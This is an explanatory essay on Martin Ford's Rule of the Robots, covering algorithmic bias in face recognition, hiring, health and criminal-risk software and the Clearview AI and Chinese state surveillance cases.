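# Martin Ford on algorithmic bias, privacy and surveillance in Rule of the Robots

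## Martin Ford, the book and the technology it describes

Martin Ford is an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and their effects on work and society. He has a computer engineering degree from the University of Michigan and a graduate business degree from the University of California, Los Angeles, and he founded a software development firm in Silicon Valley. His best-known book, *Rise of the Robots* (2015), argued that automation threatens educated professionals as well as factory workers. It won the Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year Award. For his next book, he interviewed 23 prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs.

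Ford's main subject has always been jobs, but he wrote about bias and privacy before 2021. In *Architects of Intelligence*, his book of interviews, Ford (2018) noted evidence of racial and gender bias in certain algorithms and wrote that worries about facial recognition and privacy "seem well-founded". His 2021 book, *Rule of the Robots: How Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Everything*, covers both subjects at greater length.

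### The book and its reception

In *Rule of the Robots*, Ford (2021) sets out his argument in eight chapters. The first two introduce AI as a disruptive force and compare it to electricity, and the third gives a realist's view of that comparison. Chapter 4 covers the effort to build intelligent machines, chapter 5 covers deep learning, the technique behind most of the field's recent progress, and chapter 6 covers jobs and the economy. Chapters 7 and 8 are titled "China and the Rise of the AI Surveillance State" and "AI Risks".

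State surveillance thus has its own chapter, but no chapter title mentions algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how an automated system treats groups of people or makes errors about them. The science writer Brian Clegg, reviewing *Rule of the Robots*, discusses biased decisions after the China material and alongside autonomous weapons, an order that fits chapter 8. On its page for the book, the publisher warns that AI can learn bigoted attitudes from people and perpetuate them, and that it gives authoritarian governments such as China's new means of social control.

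Reviewers mostly liked the book, though they valued different parts of it. Paul Garbarino, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found Ford's case about jobs persuasive. His review, *The artificial intelligence storm is upon us* (Garbarino, 2022), is almost entirely about that case and mentions surveillance only in a closing list of other topics. Clegg thought Ford a little too pessimistic about employment, but found his account of China clearer and more detailed than any he had seen elsewhere. The New York Journal of Books' review of *Rule of the Robots* called the book sobering and realistic, and said it turns "from utopia to dystopia" in the last three chapters. Advance praise came from eminent figures including James Manyika, Stuart Russell and Judea Pearl, but Ford had interviewed all three for *Architects of Intelligence*, so their endorsements carry less weight than the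 independent reviews.

### AI as electricity

The book's premise is that AI is becoming a utility like electricity, which supports nearly every kind of work, unlike a tool made for one job. In a passage from chapter 6 that Garbarino quotes, Ford calls AI a general-purpose technology that will "scale across and invade every aspect of our economy and society". In *Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Everything w/ Martin Ford*, a podcast interview about the new book, Ford told Luke Robert Mason how he expects this to happen. Cloud computing, which lets businesses rent computing power over the internet, delivers AI much as power lines deliver electricity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete to sell access, the price falls, and a company can use AI without employing anyone with a doctorate in computer science.

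The premise matters for bias and surveillance because of that delivery system. A skewed screening program harms applicants at every firm that buys it, whereas a prejudiced hiring manager harms only the applicants that manager meets. The firms may also lack the expertise to notice the skew. Abuse can spread in the same way, since software that lets one police force track people costs little to copy for another.

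According to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's review of *Rule of the Robots*, Ford admits that comparing AI to electricity is flawed because people everywhere regard electricity as a force for good, while algorithms can invade privacy and put people in prison. Clegg makes the more basic objection that electricity can power anything but AI only manipulates information, so the electric motor or the silicon chip would be a better comparison. He also argues that AI can hardly be the next electricity because it runs on electricity.

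Both points are fair criticisms of the grander claims in the early chapters, but neither weakens the argument about harms much. Screening job applicants and matching faces are forms of information manipulation. Chips are also widespread enough for Ford's argument, and a design flaw in a common chip affects every device that contains it.

The analogy misleads in a different respect, because electric current is the same at every socket, while AI systems differ from one another. A fault in one company's face-matching software does not affect another company's résumé screener unless the two share data or components. The premise therefore supports the claim that a flaw can spread widely, but how far a particular flaw spreads depends on who uses the same system.

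### How a system learns from data

Ford describes two traditions in AI. In the older, symbolic tradition, programmers wrote knowledge into a system and had it reason from that knowledge. In machine learning, which has dominated the field since about 2012, programmers supply data and let an algorithm find the patterns. The most successful variety, deep learning, uses artificial neural networks, which are loosely modeled on the connections between brain cells. Ford traces the idea back to the 1940s. He told Mason that the difference now is fast computers and enormous quantities of data.

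A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest kind of training, developers collect training data, which are examples with the right answer attached, such as photographs with the name of the person shown. The weights start random, so the network's first answers are useless. For each batch of examples, a formula measures how wrong the answers are, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds the answers become good, and the developers test the network on examples they held back.

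Nothing in this procedure checks whether the examples are fair. The program reduces the *average* error, and an average can hide a great deal. Suppose that 95% of the faces in the training data belong to group A and 5% to group B. Then:

average error = 0.95 × (error on A) + 0.05 × (error on B)

Cutting the error on group A by one percentage point improves the average as much as cutting the error on group B by nineteen points. Where the two goals compete, training will tend to favor A, even if no developer intended it. Bias can also come from the "right answers" used in training and testing. If these are past decisions by biased people, the system that best reproduces those decisions will score highest in testing.

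Such faults are hard to find by inspection. Ford points out that often nobody understands exactly how a trained system reaches its conclusions, and there is usually no single line of code to correct. Good test results can also be misleading. In an excerpt from chapter 5 published in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, Ford describes an experiment on a DeepMind system that had learned to play the Atari game Breakout at a superhuman level. When researchers at the robotics company Vicarious moved the paddle a few pixels up the screen, the system's performance collapsed, and only retraining from scratch could restore it. Engineers call this weakness brittleness. Because of it, a face-matching system tested on well-lit portraits, for example, may not do equally well on grainy security footage.

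Clegg complains that Ford leaves out a related problem, catastrophic forgetting. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs may lose that ability when developers then train it on chairs and tables. Anyone who tries to fix a biased system by training it further on new examples therefore has to test it again on everybody, including the people it used to handle well.

### How a face search works

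Facial recognition applies such a network to photographs. The software first finds the face in the image, crops it, and usually rotates and scales it so that the eyes sit in a standard position. The network then turns the cropped face into a list of numbers, often several hundred. No single number represents a feature as simple as the width of a nose. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people so that it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

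The system then calculates how similar two lists are. A common measure, cosine similarity, treats each list as an arrow from a shared starting point and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. A score of 1 means that the arrows point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the lists have little in common. The system scores the new face against every face in the gallery, the database of known faces. It then returns a ranked list of candidates that meet the threshold, a minimum score chosen by the operator or the vendor.

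Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which the system wrongly pairs images of two different people, but it also makes the system miss more true matches, because a person's face looks different with age, lighting and camera angle. Some police systems apply no threshold and return a fixed number of the closest faces, even when the person in the picture is not in the gallery.

The gallery and the training data are different collections, although both may contain the faces of people who never agreed to be included. Training happens once, or at long intervals. Adding someone to a gallery takes one photograph and no retraining, so a gallery can grow as fast as its owner can collect pictures.

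People use the words "facial recognition" for two tasks that carry very different risks. Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks a face against a single claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a face against a whole gallery to find out who the person is. The number of comparisons makes the difference. Suppose that a system wrongly pairs two strangers once in every million comparisons. A stranger who picks up a locked phone has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it. A search of a gallery of ten million faces, at the same threshold, will on average return ten false matches:

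10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

A police department can therefore learn very little from an accuracy figure for phone unlocking. The consequences of an error also differ, since the owner of a phone usually types a passcode when verification fails, while a failed identification may lead the police to visit someone who had nothing to do with the crime and does not know that a search took place.

### Present harms and distant ones

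Face search uses only what Ford calls narrow AI, systems that each perform one specific task. He distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human ability in every area, and from superintelligence, which would exceed it. In 2021 he based his ranking of risks on that distinction.

Mason asked Ford about Elon Musk's warnings that AI could threaten human existence. Ford agreed that people might lose control of a machine far smarter than they are, and he was glad that specialists such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom were working on the problem. But he said that general AI was at least decades away and that the dangers of superintelligence might be 50 or 100 years off. He thought the public should focus on harms that had already begun or would matter within a couple of years, naming job losses, weapons, security threats and biased systems. Too much concern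 with the far future, in his view, "distracts us from what we need to be focused on right now".

Garbarino reports that most of the experts Ford surveyed put AGI at least half a century away, and Clegg gives the most likely figure as more than 80 years. The chapter 5 excerpt helps explain these long estimates. Progress in the 2010s had come mainly from building larger networks and feeding them more data, and Ford saw increasing evidence that this approach was "beginning to sputter out". He cited Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, who said in 2019 that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold a year and that nobody could afford one costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Ford also thought that larger networks were very unlikely to understand objects as people do without more fundamental innovations.

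That forecast has aged badly, as Ford's own recent writing shows. His article *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, published in In These Times on August 27, 2026, describes astonishing advances in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It cites an estimated $410 billion in combined 2025 spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It also reports that many top AI experts believe the industry might achieve AGI within roughly five years, and that many in the field expect superintelligence soon afterward. Ford attributes these dates to the experts rather than offering them as his own forecast. Still, the expert opinion he draws on has shifted since 2021, from the second half of the century to the early 2030s.

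Ford's long timeline supported his advice that the public could leave superintelligence to a few specialists for the time being. With AGI possibly five years off, that advice needs a new defense. Someone might argue that biased systems certainly harm people while a loss of control remains speculative, or that lawmakers know how to regulate police searches but not a superintelligence. Both arguments are open to dispute. Ford also worried that concern about superintelligence would distract the public from more immediate risks. Public attention is limited, but if both kinds of risk fall within the same few years, attention to either can distract from the other.

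The case for acting on bias and surveillance does not depend on the long timeline. A face search can already send the police to the wrong door. Ford made the same point about autonomous weapons in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, where he worried about what people would do with machines "no more intelligent than an iPhone" that are ruthlessly good at finding and killing targets. The danger comes from a system's competence at a narrow task and the purposes of whoever controls it. If anything, faster progress strengthens this part of the argument, because it gives the same people more capable tools sooner.

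Ford's latest work has nonetheless returned to employment. A revised *Rise of the Robots* came out on June 2, 2026. In *A new edition of "Rise of the Robots" will be available*, Ford (2026) says that it covers generative AI, robotics and their implications for the economy and the job market. On its page for *Rise of the Robots* (2026), the publisher, Hachette Book Group, likewise describes attorneys, financial analysts and software developers as at risk of replacement. Neither text mentions bias or surveillance. The 416-page book may still discuss them, since both texts are only short publicity, but the description of *Rule of the Robots* five years earlier had named both bias and social control among its selling points.

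## Bias in facial recognition and automated decisions

In an interview with Mason that the FUTURES Podcast (2022) released that February, Ford said briefly that AI résumé screeners had shown bias by race or gender. He said racial bias had also turned up in American criminal justice, where the stakes are much higher. He named no product or study. He proposed auditing AI systems for fairness and regulating some of their uses.

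Four years earlier, in *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford had told James Manyika, then chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute, that people hope AI will be free of human prejudice, but that the training data "encapsulates human bias, so the algorithm picks it up". Manyika agreed and added that data can mislead an algorithm even when nobody involved is prejudiced. For example, the police record more crime in neighborhoods they patrol heavily. Lenders know more about people who pay by card than about people who pay in cash, so a lending algorithm may predict less accurately for the cash payers and turn more of them down.

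Prejudice in the data is therefore one source of bias among several. Clegg's review indicates that *Rule of the Robots* covers both accidental and intentional bias. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a 1996 scheme by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in which preexisting bias comes from social institutions, technical bias from the limits of the technology, and emergent bias from the way people use a system. The fix depends on the source. More photographs can help a face-matching system trained on too few dark-skinned faces, but a system trained on unfair hiring records cannot be fixed by adding more of the same records.

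### Unrepresentative faces

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, whose work Manyika mentioned to Ford, ran the best-known test of face software. For *Gender Shades* (2018), they collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by sex and skin tone. They used the photographs to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female. The products got at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men wrong, but up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

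Buolamwini and Gebru could not see the companies' training data, so their evidence for the gap was stronger than their evidence for its cause. They showed that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86% of another, so a developer who relied on either could easily have missed the gap.

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested how well 189 algorithms recognize who a person is, which is a different task from guessing the person's sex. It used about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. In one-to-one matching, many algorithms produced between 10 and 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. That suggests the training data matters, although NIST did not test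 the cause directly.

A network trained on few faces from a group may not learn to tell its members apart well. It would then score two strangers from that group as more similar, and more such pairs would pass the threshold, which is the same for everyone, and be wrongly matched.

### Past decisions and stand-ins

Amazon's experimental hiring tool is the standard example of a system that copied past decisions. Its engineers trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it rated applicants from one to five stars. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a sports team, and graduates of two women's colleges. Edwards (2020) explains in *The quest to make AI less prejudiced* that the tool probably learned this bias from Amazon's record of hiring women at lower rates, not from data that left women out.

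The engineers edited out the terms they had found, but executives lost confidence that the tool would not start using others, and Amazon scrapped it in 2017. The company told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case is therefore good evidence of how bias arises, but it provides little evidence that biased software kept anyone from getting a job.

The names of the colleges worked as a proxy, information that stands in for other information. Deleting the applicant's sex from a résumé does little good if the college's name reveals it. Advertisers have used proxies deliberately. Edwards notes that as recently as 2016, Facebook let them target people by "ethnic affinity", a category based on interests that could stand in for race. The company removed 5,000 such categories in 2018.

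A proxy can also replace the outcome that a system is supposed to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a 2019 paper by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developers wanted to predict medical need but trained it to predict medical costs. According to Edwards, Black patients with a chronic condition incurred about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients, for reasons that included lower incomes and discrimination by doctors. Because their costs were lower, the algorithm rated them as healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the error would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

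Police records have a similar weakness, because they show where officers found crime, which is not always where it occurred. O'Reilly's *Is AI Ready for Morality?* describes PredPol, software that predicts where and when crimes will happen, as an attempt to reduce human bias in policing. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group tested PredPol's algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. In their simulation, the algorithm directed police toward Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Officers who followed such predictions would make more arrests in the same places, and those arrests would be added to the data used for later predictions.

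### Face recognition since 2019

Public testing did improve some products. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies tested originally had released better versions. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product, which was not in the first test, misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women. These results are encouraging for Ford's remedy, but they suggest that companies fix problems when an auditor publicly embarrasses them and that their competitors may not follow.

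Protests over police racism added to the pressure. Science Friday (2020) reported in June that IBM had said it would stop its facial recognition research, and that Amazon and Microsoft had paused plans to supply the technology to US police.

The best facial recognition algorithms have improved a great deal, and some writers think the companies have largely solved the technical problem. Reason's *Is Facial Recognition a Useful Public Safety Tool or Something Sinister?*, published in January 2024, claims that differences by race, gender and age are now so small that they are "statistically insignificant". It also notes that Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, ranked among the most accurate companies in NIST's tests. But a good result for one company doesn't show that the others do as well, because NIST's 2019 results varied widely between algorithms. A guest on WHYY's *Biased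 Intelligence* also pointed out that the size of the gap depends on which algorithm the police use and on its settings.

Facial recognition used by British police is a recent counterexample. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm used to search the Police National Database, and The Guardian reported the results in December 2025. When the person pictured was not among the images searched, the algorithm returned a wrong candidate at a low match threshold in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

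After learning of the bias, police chiefs raised the threshold, which cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. They lowered it again when forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, so the bias persisted partly because of a decision by people who knew about it.

### From a false match to an arrest

Even an algorithm with equal error rates for every group can endanger innocent people when the gallery is very large. Suppose that a gallery holds 3 billion photographs, each of a different person, and that the system wrongly pairs two strangers once in every 10 million comparisons. These figures are illustrative. A single search will on average return:

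3,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 300 wrong candidates

The system correctly rules out 99.99999% of strangers, yet only one name in about 301 is correct when the search finds the culprit, and none is correct when he is not in the gallery. Police will look only at the closest few candidates, but those are the people who look most like the culprit out of 3 billion. If the false match rate is ten times higher for one group, a search for a suspect from that group will turn up about ten times as many innocent people from the same number of that group's photographs.

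The resemblance then biases the rest of the investigation. An officer puts the candidate's photograph in a lineup, and a witness picks it because it looks like the culprit, which is also why the software chose it. The identification seems to be independent evidence but mostly repeats the search result.

Schneier on Security's *Computers and Video Surveillance* (2019) predicted that false positives in surveillance would lead to "harassment and worse". In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, over the theft of watches from a shop. A face search had matched his driver's license photo to security footage, and a security contractor who had seen only the footage then picked him out of a photo lineup. According to National Geographic's *The battle for the soul of artificial intelligence*, the American Civil Liberties Union considers this the first known wrongful arrest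 in the United States to result from a false face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but by then Williams had missed work and spent thousands of dollars on legal fees, and his family and neighbors had seen him arrested.

Darren Walker (2024), then president of the Ford Foundation, counts at least two more Black men whom Detroit police falsely arrested after face searches. One of them considered pleading guilty to a crime he had not committed. Walker also states that Detroit's system misidentifies suspects more than 90% of the time. A system that returns a long list of candidates for each picture will, by design, be wrong about nearly all of them. More troubling, Walker says Detroit police ran searches almost exclusively on Black people. Black residents would therefore suffer nearly all of the software's mistakes even if it were equally accurate for everyone, which is emergent bias in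 Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense.

Such arrests have continued. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a face search and a photo lineup, although he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim described. He spent more than two days in jail. In July 2025, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited. She spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time.

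In both cases, evidence that would have cleared the suspect existed before the arrest, but nobody checked it in time. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 police departments had arrested people based on face matches without independent evidence tying them to the crime. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from a long-running Stanford study of AI, had described the danger that people may treat an algorithm's conclusions as certainties. Better software would reduce false matches, but police could still fail to check a suspect's alibi.

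### What an audit of COMPAS can settle

Ford's remedy is to test the system for fairness, which the dispute over COMPAS, risk-scoring software used by US courts, shows is harder than it sounds. Rubel, Castro and Pham explain in *Algorithms and Autonomy* that the software uses many facts about a defendant, including current charges, prior arrests, employment and housing. It produces separate scores for the risk of failing to appear in court or being arrested before trial, of committing any new offense, and of committing a violent one.

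In May 2016, the news organization ProPublica published an analysis that was in effect an outside audit of COMPAS. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The false positive rate, meaning the share flagged among people who did not reoffend, was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

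The developer, Northpointe, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely this defendant is to reoffend, and a flagged defendant was about equally likely to do so whether Black or white. Both sides were right about the numbers:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |
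| Share of reoffenders not flagged | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 44.9% | 23.5% |

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that these quantities constrain one another:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate and p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the system fails to flag.

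The formula follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend. If the FNR is 0.35, the system flags 65% of them, or 325. If the PPV is 0.6, those 325 make up 60% of everyone flagged, so the system also flags about 217 people who do not reoffend. Dividing 217 by the 500 non-reoffenders gives a false positive rate of about 43%. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.3 and the same FNR and PPV, the system flags 195 of the 300 reoffenders and 130 of the 700 others, for a false positive rate of about 19%.

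The two groups in this example differ only in their base rates. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no system can have both equal predictive value and equal error rates across groups. Manyika mentioned this result to Ford in 2018, but when Ford later called for audits, he did not say which kind of fairness an auditor should require.

Choosing between these measures is a moral decision. The argument for equal false positive rates is that Black defendants who would not have reoffended should be no more likely to be flagged than white defendants who would not have. Equal predictive value means that a score carries the same information about everyone, so judges need not adjust it for race. A court could equalize the false positive rates by flagging Black defendants only at a higher score than white defendants, but that would treat people differently by race and might well be illegal.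 Edwards lists several other measures of fairness, each with some claim to be the right one.

Northpointe's defense also depends on the data, because COMPAS predicts new charges or arrests, which partly reflect where the police look. Joi Ito, a technologist who taught a class on the subject, asks whether rearrest reveals more about police practice or about the person arrested. If officers arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the true base rates are closer together than the table suggests, and the scores overstate Black defendants' risk. An auditor with only arrest records cannot tell by how much.

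Audits can still settle simpler questions. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found that COMPAS predicted correctly about 65% of the time. Groups of untrained volunteers who read short descriptions of the same defendants were right 67% of the time. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions performed about as well. A court could reasonably reject COMPAS on those grounds without deciding what fairness means.

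### Whether AI can reduce discrimination

In the introduction to *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford reports that several of his interviewees hoped AI would become a powerful tool against discrimination. Manyika gave bail and hiring as examples. Judges have their own prejudices, and their decisions may vary with the time of day. Employers have prejudices too. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 invented résumés, and white-sounding names brought about 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones.

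The best evidence for the hopeful view comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City arrests and compared its predictions with judges' decisions. They estimated that following the algorithm could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This was a simulation, and real judges may ignore a score or follow it selectively. But it shows that a biased algorithm should be compared with the biased person it would replace.

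The same idea can now be tested in hiring, because employers have begun to use large language models to screen applicants. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications and gave Black men lower scores. An and colleagues estimated that these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. That is much smaller than the gap in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, though the two studies measured different things.

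Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a different pattern in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). Instructions to avoid discrimination seemed to work in simple tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps in interview rates reached 12%, favoring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks then reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every case by altering the models' internal calculations.

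These results don't fit well with Ford's explanation. If models only absorbed prejudice from old data, they should favor white men. Instead, the direction of the bias changed with the model and the prompt, perhaps because developers also train chatbots to avoid offensive stereotypes and sometimes overcorrect. Employers have since moved on to newer models, whose biases may differ again. Auditors therefore have to test the employer's actual model, instructions and job descriptions, and repeat the test after each update. They can do this by giving the model the same résumé under a thousand names, which wouldn't work with a human manager, who would soon notice the repetition.

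AI recommendations need testing even when a person makes the final decision. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without biased advice, participants chose white and nonwhite candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favored one race, participants followed that preference up to 90% of the time.

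## Privacy and state surveillance

In February 2019, two men fought in an Indiana park. One shot the other and ran, and a witness filmed it on a phone. According to The Irish Times, which takes the case from *Rule of the Robots*, the Indiana State Police ran images from the video through a facial recognition system they had been trying out. It immediately matched the gunman to a social media video whose description included his name. Police solved the crime in 20 minutes, although they had never arrested the man before and he had no driver's license.

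A search of the mugshots and license photos that police usually rely on would have missed him. The new system came from Clearview AI, a New York startup that had built its database from pictures on the web.

### A gallery built from public pictures

Clearview uses crawlers, programs that go from one public web page to the next. The crawlers look for human faces and copy each image they find, according to a British tribunal ruling, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025). The company then makes every face searchable. Judge Hamilton (2026) writes in *In re Clearview AI*, a US appeals court opinion, that a customer's search returns all other photographs of the person in the database, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, politics and religion.

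The gallery has grown quickly. In a talk at the University of Virginia School of Law, the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill said it held 3 billion faces when she first heard of the company in late 2019. Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023) put it at 30 billion photos, and Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* (2026) puts it at 60 billion. Since about 8 billion people are alive, many people must appear several times.

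Before Clearview built its gallery of online photos, someone who photographed a stranger on the street learned only what the stranger looked like, because finding the stranger's other pictures online required already knowing a name. With Clearview, the face is enough to find the name. This affects people who aren't suspected of anything, since each search compares the suspect's face with every face in the gallery. People can't change their faces as they would a phone number, and they can't easily stay out of the gallery, because a friend may have posted their picture or a stranger may have caught them in the background.

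Clearview defends itself by saying that it only collects what is already public. Its co-founder Hoan Ton-That has claimed a First Amendment right to do so, and Hamilton notes that the people suing Clearview do not accuse it of hacking. But someone who lets a friend post a wedding photo expects the friend's acquaintances to see it, and has not agreed to let the police look up the guests by face.

Reason quotes a more fatalistic defense from an early investor, David Scalzo, who told Hill that the technology might lead to a dystopian future, "but you can't ban it". Large companies have held back, however. Google had the ability to build a face search by 2011 and chose not to release one, and Facebook deleted more than a billion people's face data in 2021. Their restraint did not protect anyone once a small company decided to go ahead, which is a reason to have laws.

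### What courts and regulators have done

Clearview's early customers included private companies such as the department store Macy's. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting data about people's faces. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access except in compliance with that law, and it had to let Illinois residents opt out. According to Hamilton, its only customers since then have been government agencies and their contractors.

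A separate class action, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face data is or was in the gallery, has gone less well. Clearview had too little cash for a large payment, so the lawyers agreed on the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, which meant the victims would have made more money if Clearview did better. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares for every one that went to a resident of most other states. In July 2026 the appeals court threw out the deal because nobody had represented the people who would get the least. The court did not object in principle to paying victims in equity or to leaving Clearview's business unchanged.

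European regulators have tried to restrict the gallery itself. According to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the UK's Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice over its collection of UK residents' pictures. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction because Clearview served only foreign governments. The Upper Tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge a year later.

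In that appeal, Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behavior. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's warning that an order to delete data could end its business. The campaign group Privacy International replies that only a government can claim a government's immunity, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). If Clearview won on this point, a private company could escape privacy law by choosing governments as its customers.

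Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have also imposed fines of at least €20 million each, but Clearview has no office in the European Union, and the regulators have struggled to collect. The lawsuits and fines have limited who can search the gallery but have not shrunk it. Meanwhile, the product is expanding. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could follow a face match with automated research into the person's background and associates.

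### Tracking in China

Ford expects China to go much further. "To live in China will be to have every aspect of your life tracked", he told The Irish Times. He suggested that people might not notice or care, like a frog in slowly heating water. Clegg praised the detail in the book's chapter on the subject.

A camera can record a face passing a street corner, but the police must link that face to an identity number, and the number to other records, to learn who the person is, what they buy and whom they meet. Literary Hub's *The Rise of China's State Surveillance Machinery* describes Irfan, a technician who helped build an early camera network. By 2011 he and his colleagues had the hardware they needed, but he said facial recognition was "useless" without more data, such as face images, social media posts, criminal records and card payments.

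The authorities have used this combination most harshly in Xinjiang, the home of the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. New Lines Institute's *The Global Implications of “Re-education” Technologies in Northwest China* reports that Chinese technology firms have received billions of dollars in state capital since 2014 to build a system of "re-education" there. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that police used to enter data and found that officers had to investigate people for things like using too much electricity. According to leaked government documents published that year, the police data platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to camps.

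The China Story's *AI Dreams and Authoritarian Nightmares* reports that more than one million people were sent to the camps, many for legal activities. The Chinese government called the camps vocational training centers and described the campaign as counterterrorism. Clarke (2021), in *Turning ghosts into humans*, describes how software meant to detect a "negative mindset" from a person's face was tested on a man strapped into a restraining chair. Psychologists doubt that software can reliably read emotions from faces, but a person the police flag by mistake may suffer as much as one they flag correctly.

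For most other Chinese citizens, Ford's description is too strong. Many Western accounts wrongly portray the social credit system, the best-known supposed example, as an AI that gives every citizen a score. The China Story predicted a national rollout in 2020, but Vincent Brussee, who studied the system for the German research institute MERICS, found in 2022 that no such national score existed. A few cities did try scoring residents. Much of the system concerns companies, and the rest is mainly a collection of blacklists. The most important blacklist covers people who fail to obey court judgments, usually by not paying debts, and stops them from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. The authorities had blocked about 27 million plane ticket purchases by mid-2019, but ordinary databases are enough to enforce these penalties.

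Tracking also has limits as a means of control. Weber (2025) argues in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that AI can reduce the Communist Party's need for human police, but that the population will remain inventive and unpredictable, especially when officials blunder. In November 2022, crowds in several cities protested against Covid lockdowns in full view of the cameras. Police later traced some of them through their phones, which made taking part more dangerous.

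### Selling the system abroad

Ford also worries that China will export its surveillance technology and, with it, a worldview that conflicts with Western values. Schneier on Security's *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (2025) quotes a summary of a report that calls China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the firm Yitu sold body cameras with facial recognition to Malaysian police, and that two other Chinese companies built a national surveillance network in Ecuador.

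*The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (Feldstein, 2019) discusses a 2018 agreement between Zimbabwe and the firm CloudWalk. Zimbabwe was to supply pictures of its citizens, which would help CloudWalk's software recognize dark-skinned faces. More representative training data is a standard remedy for biased software, but in this case a government was to provide the data without asking the people in the pictures.

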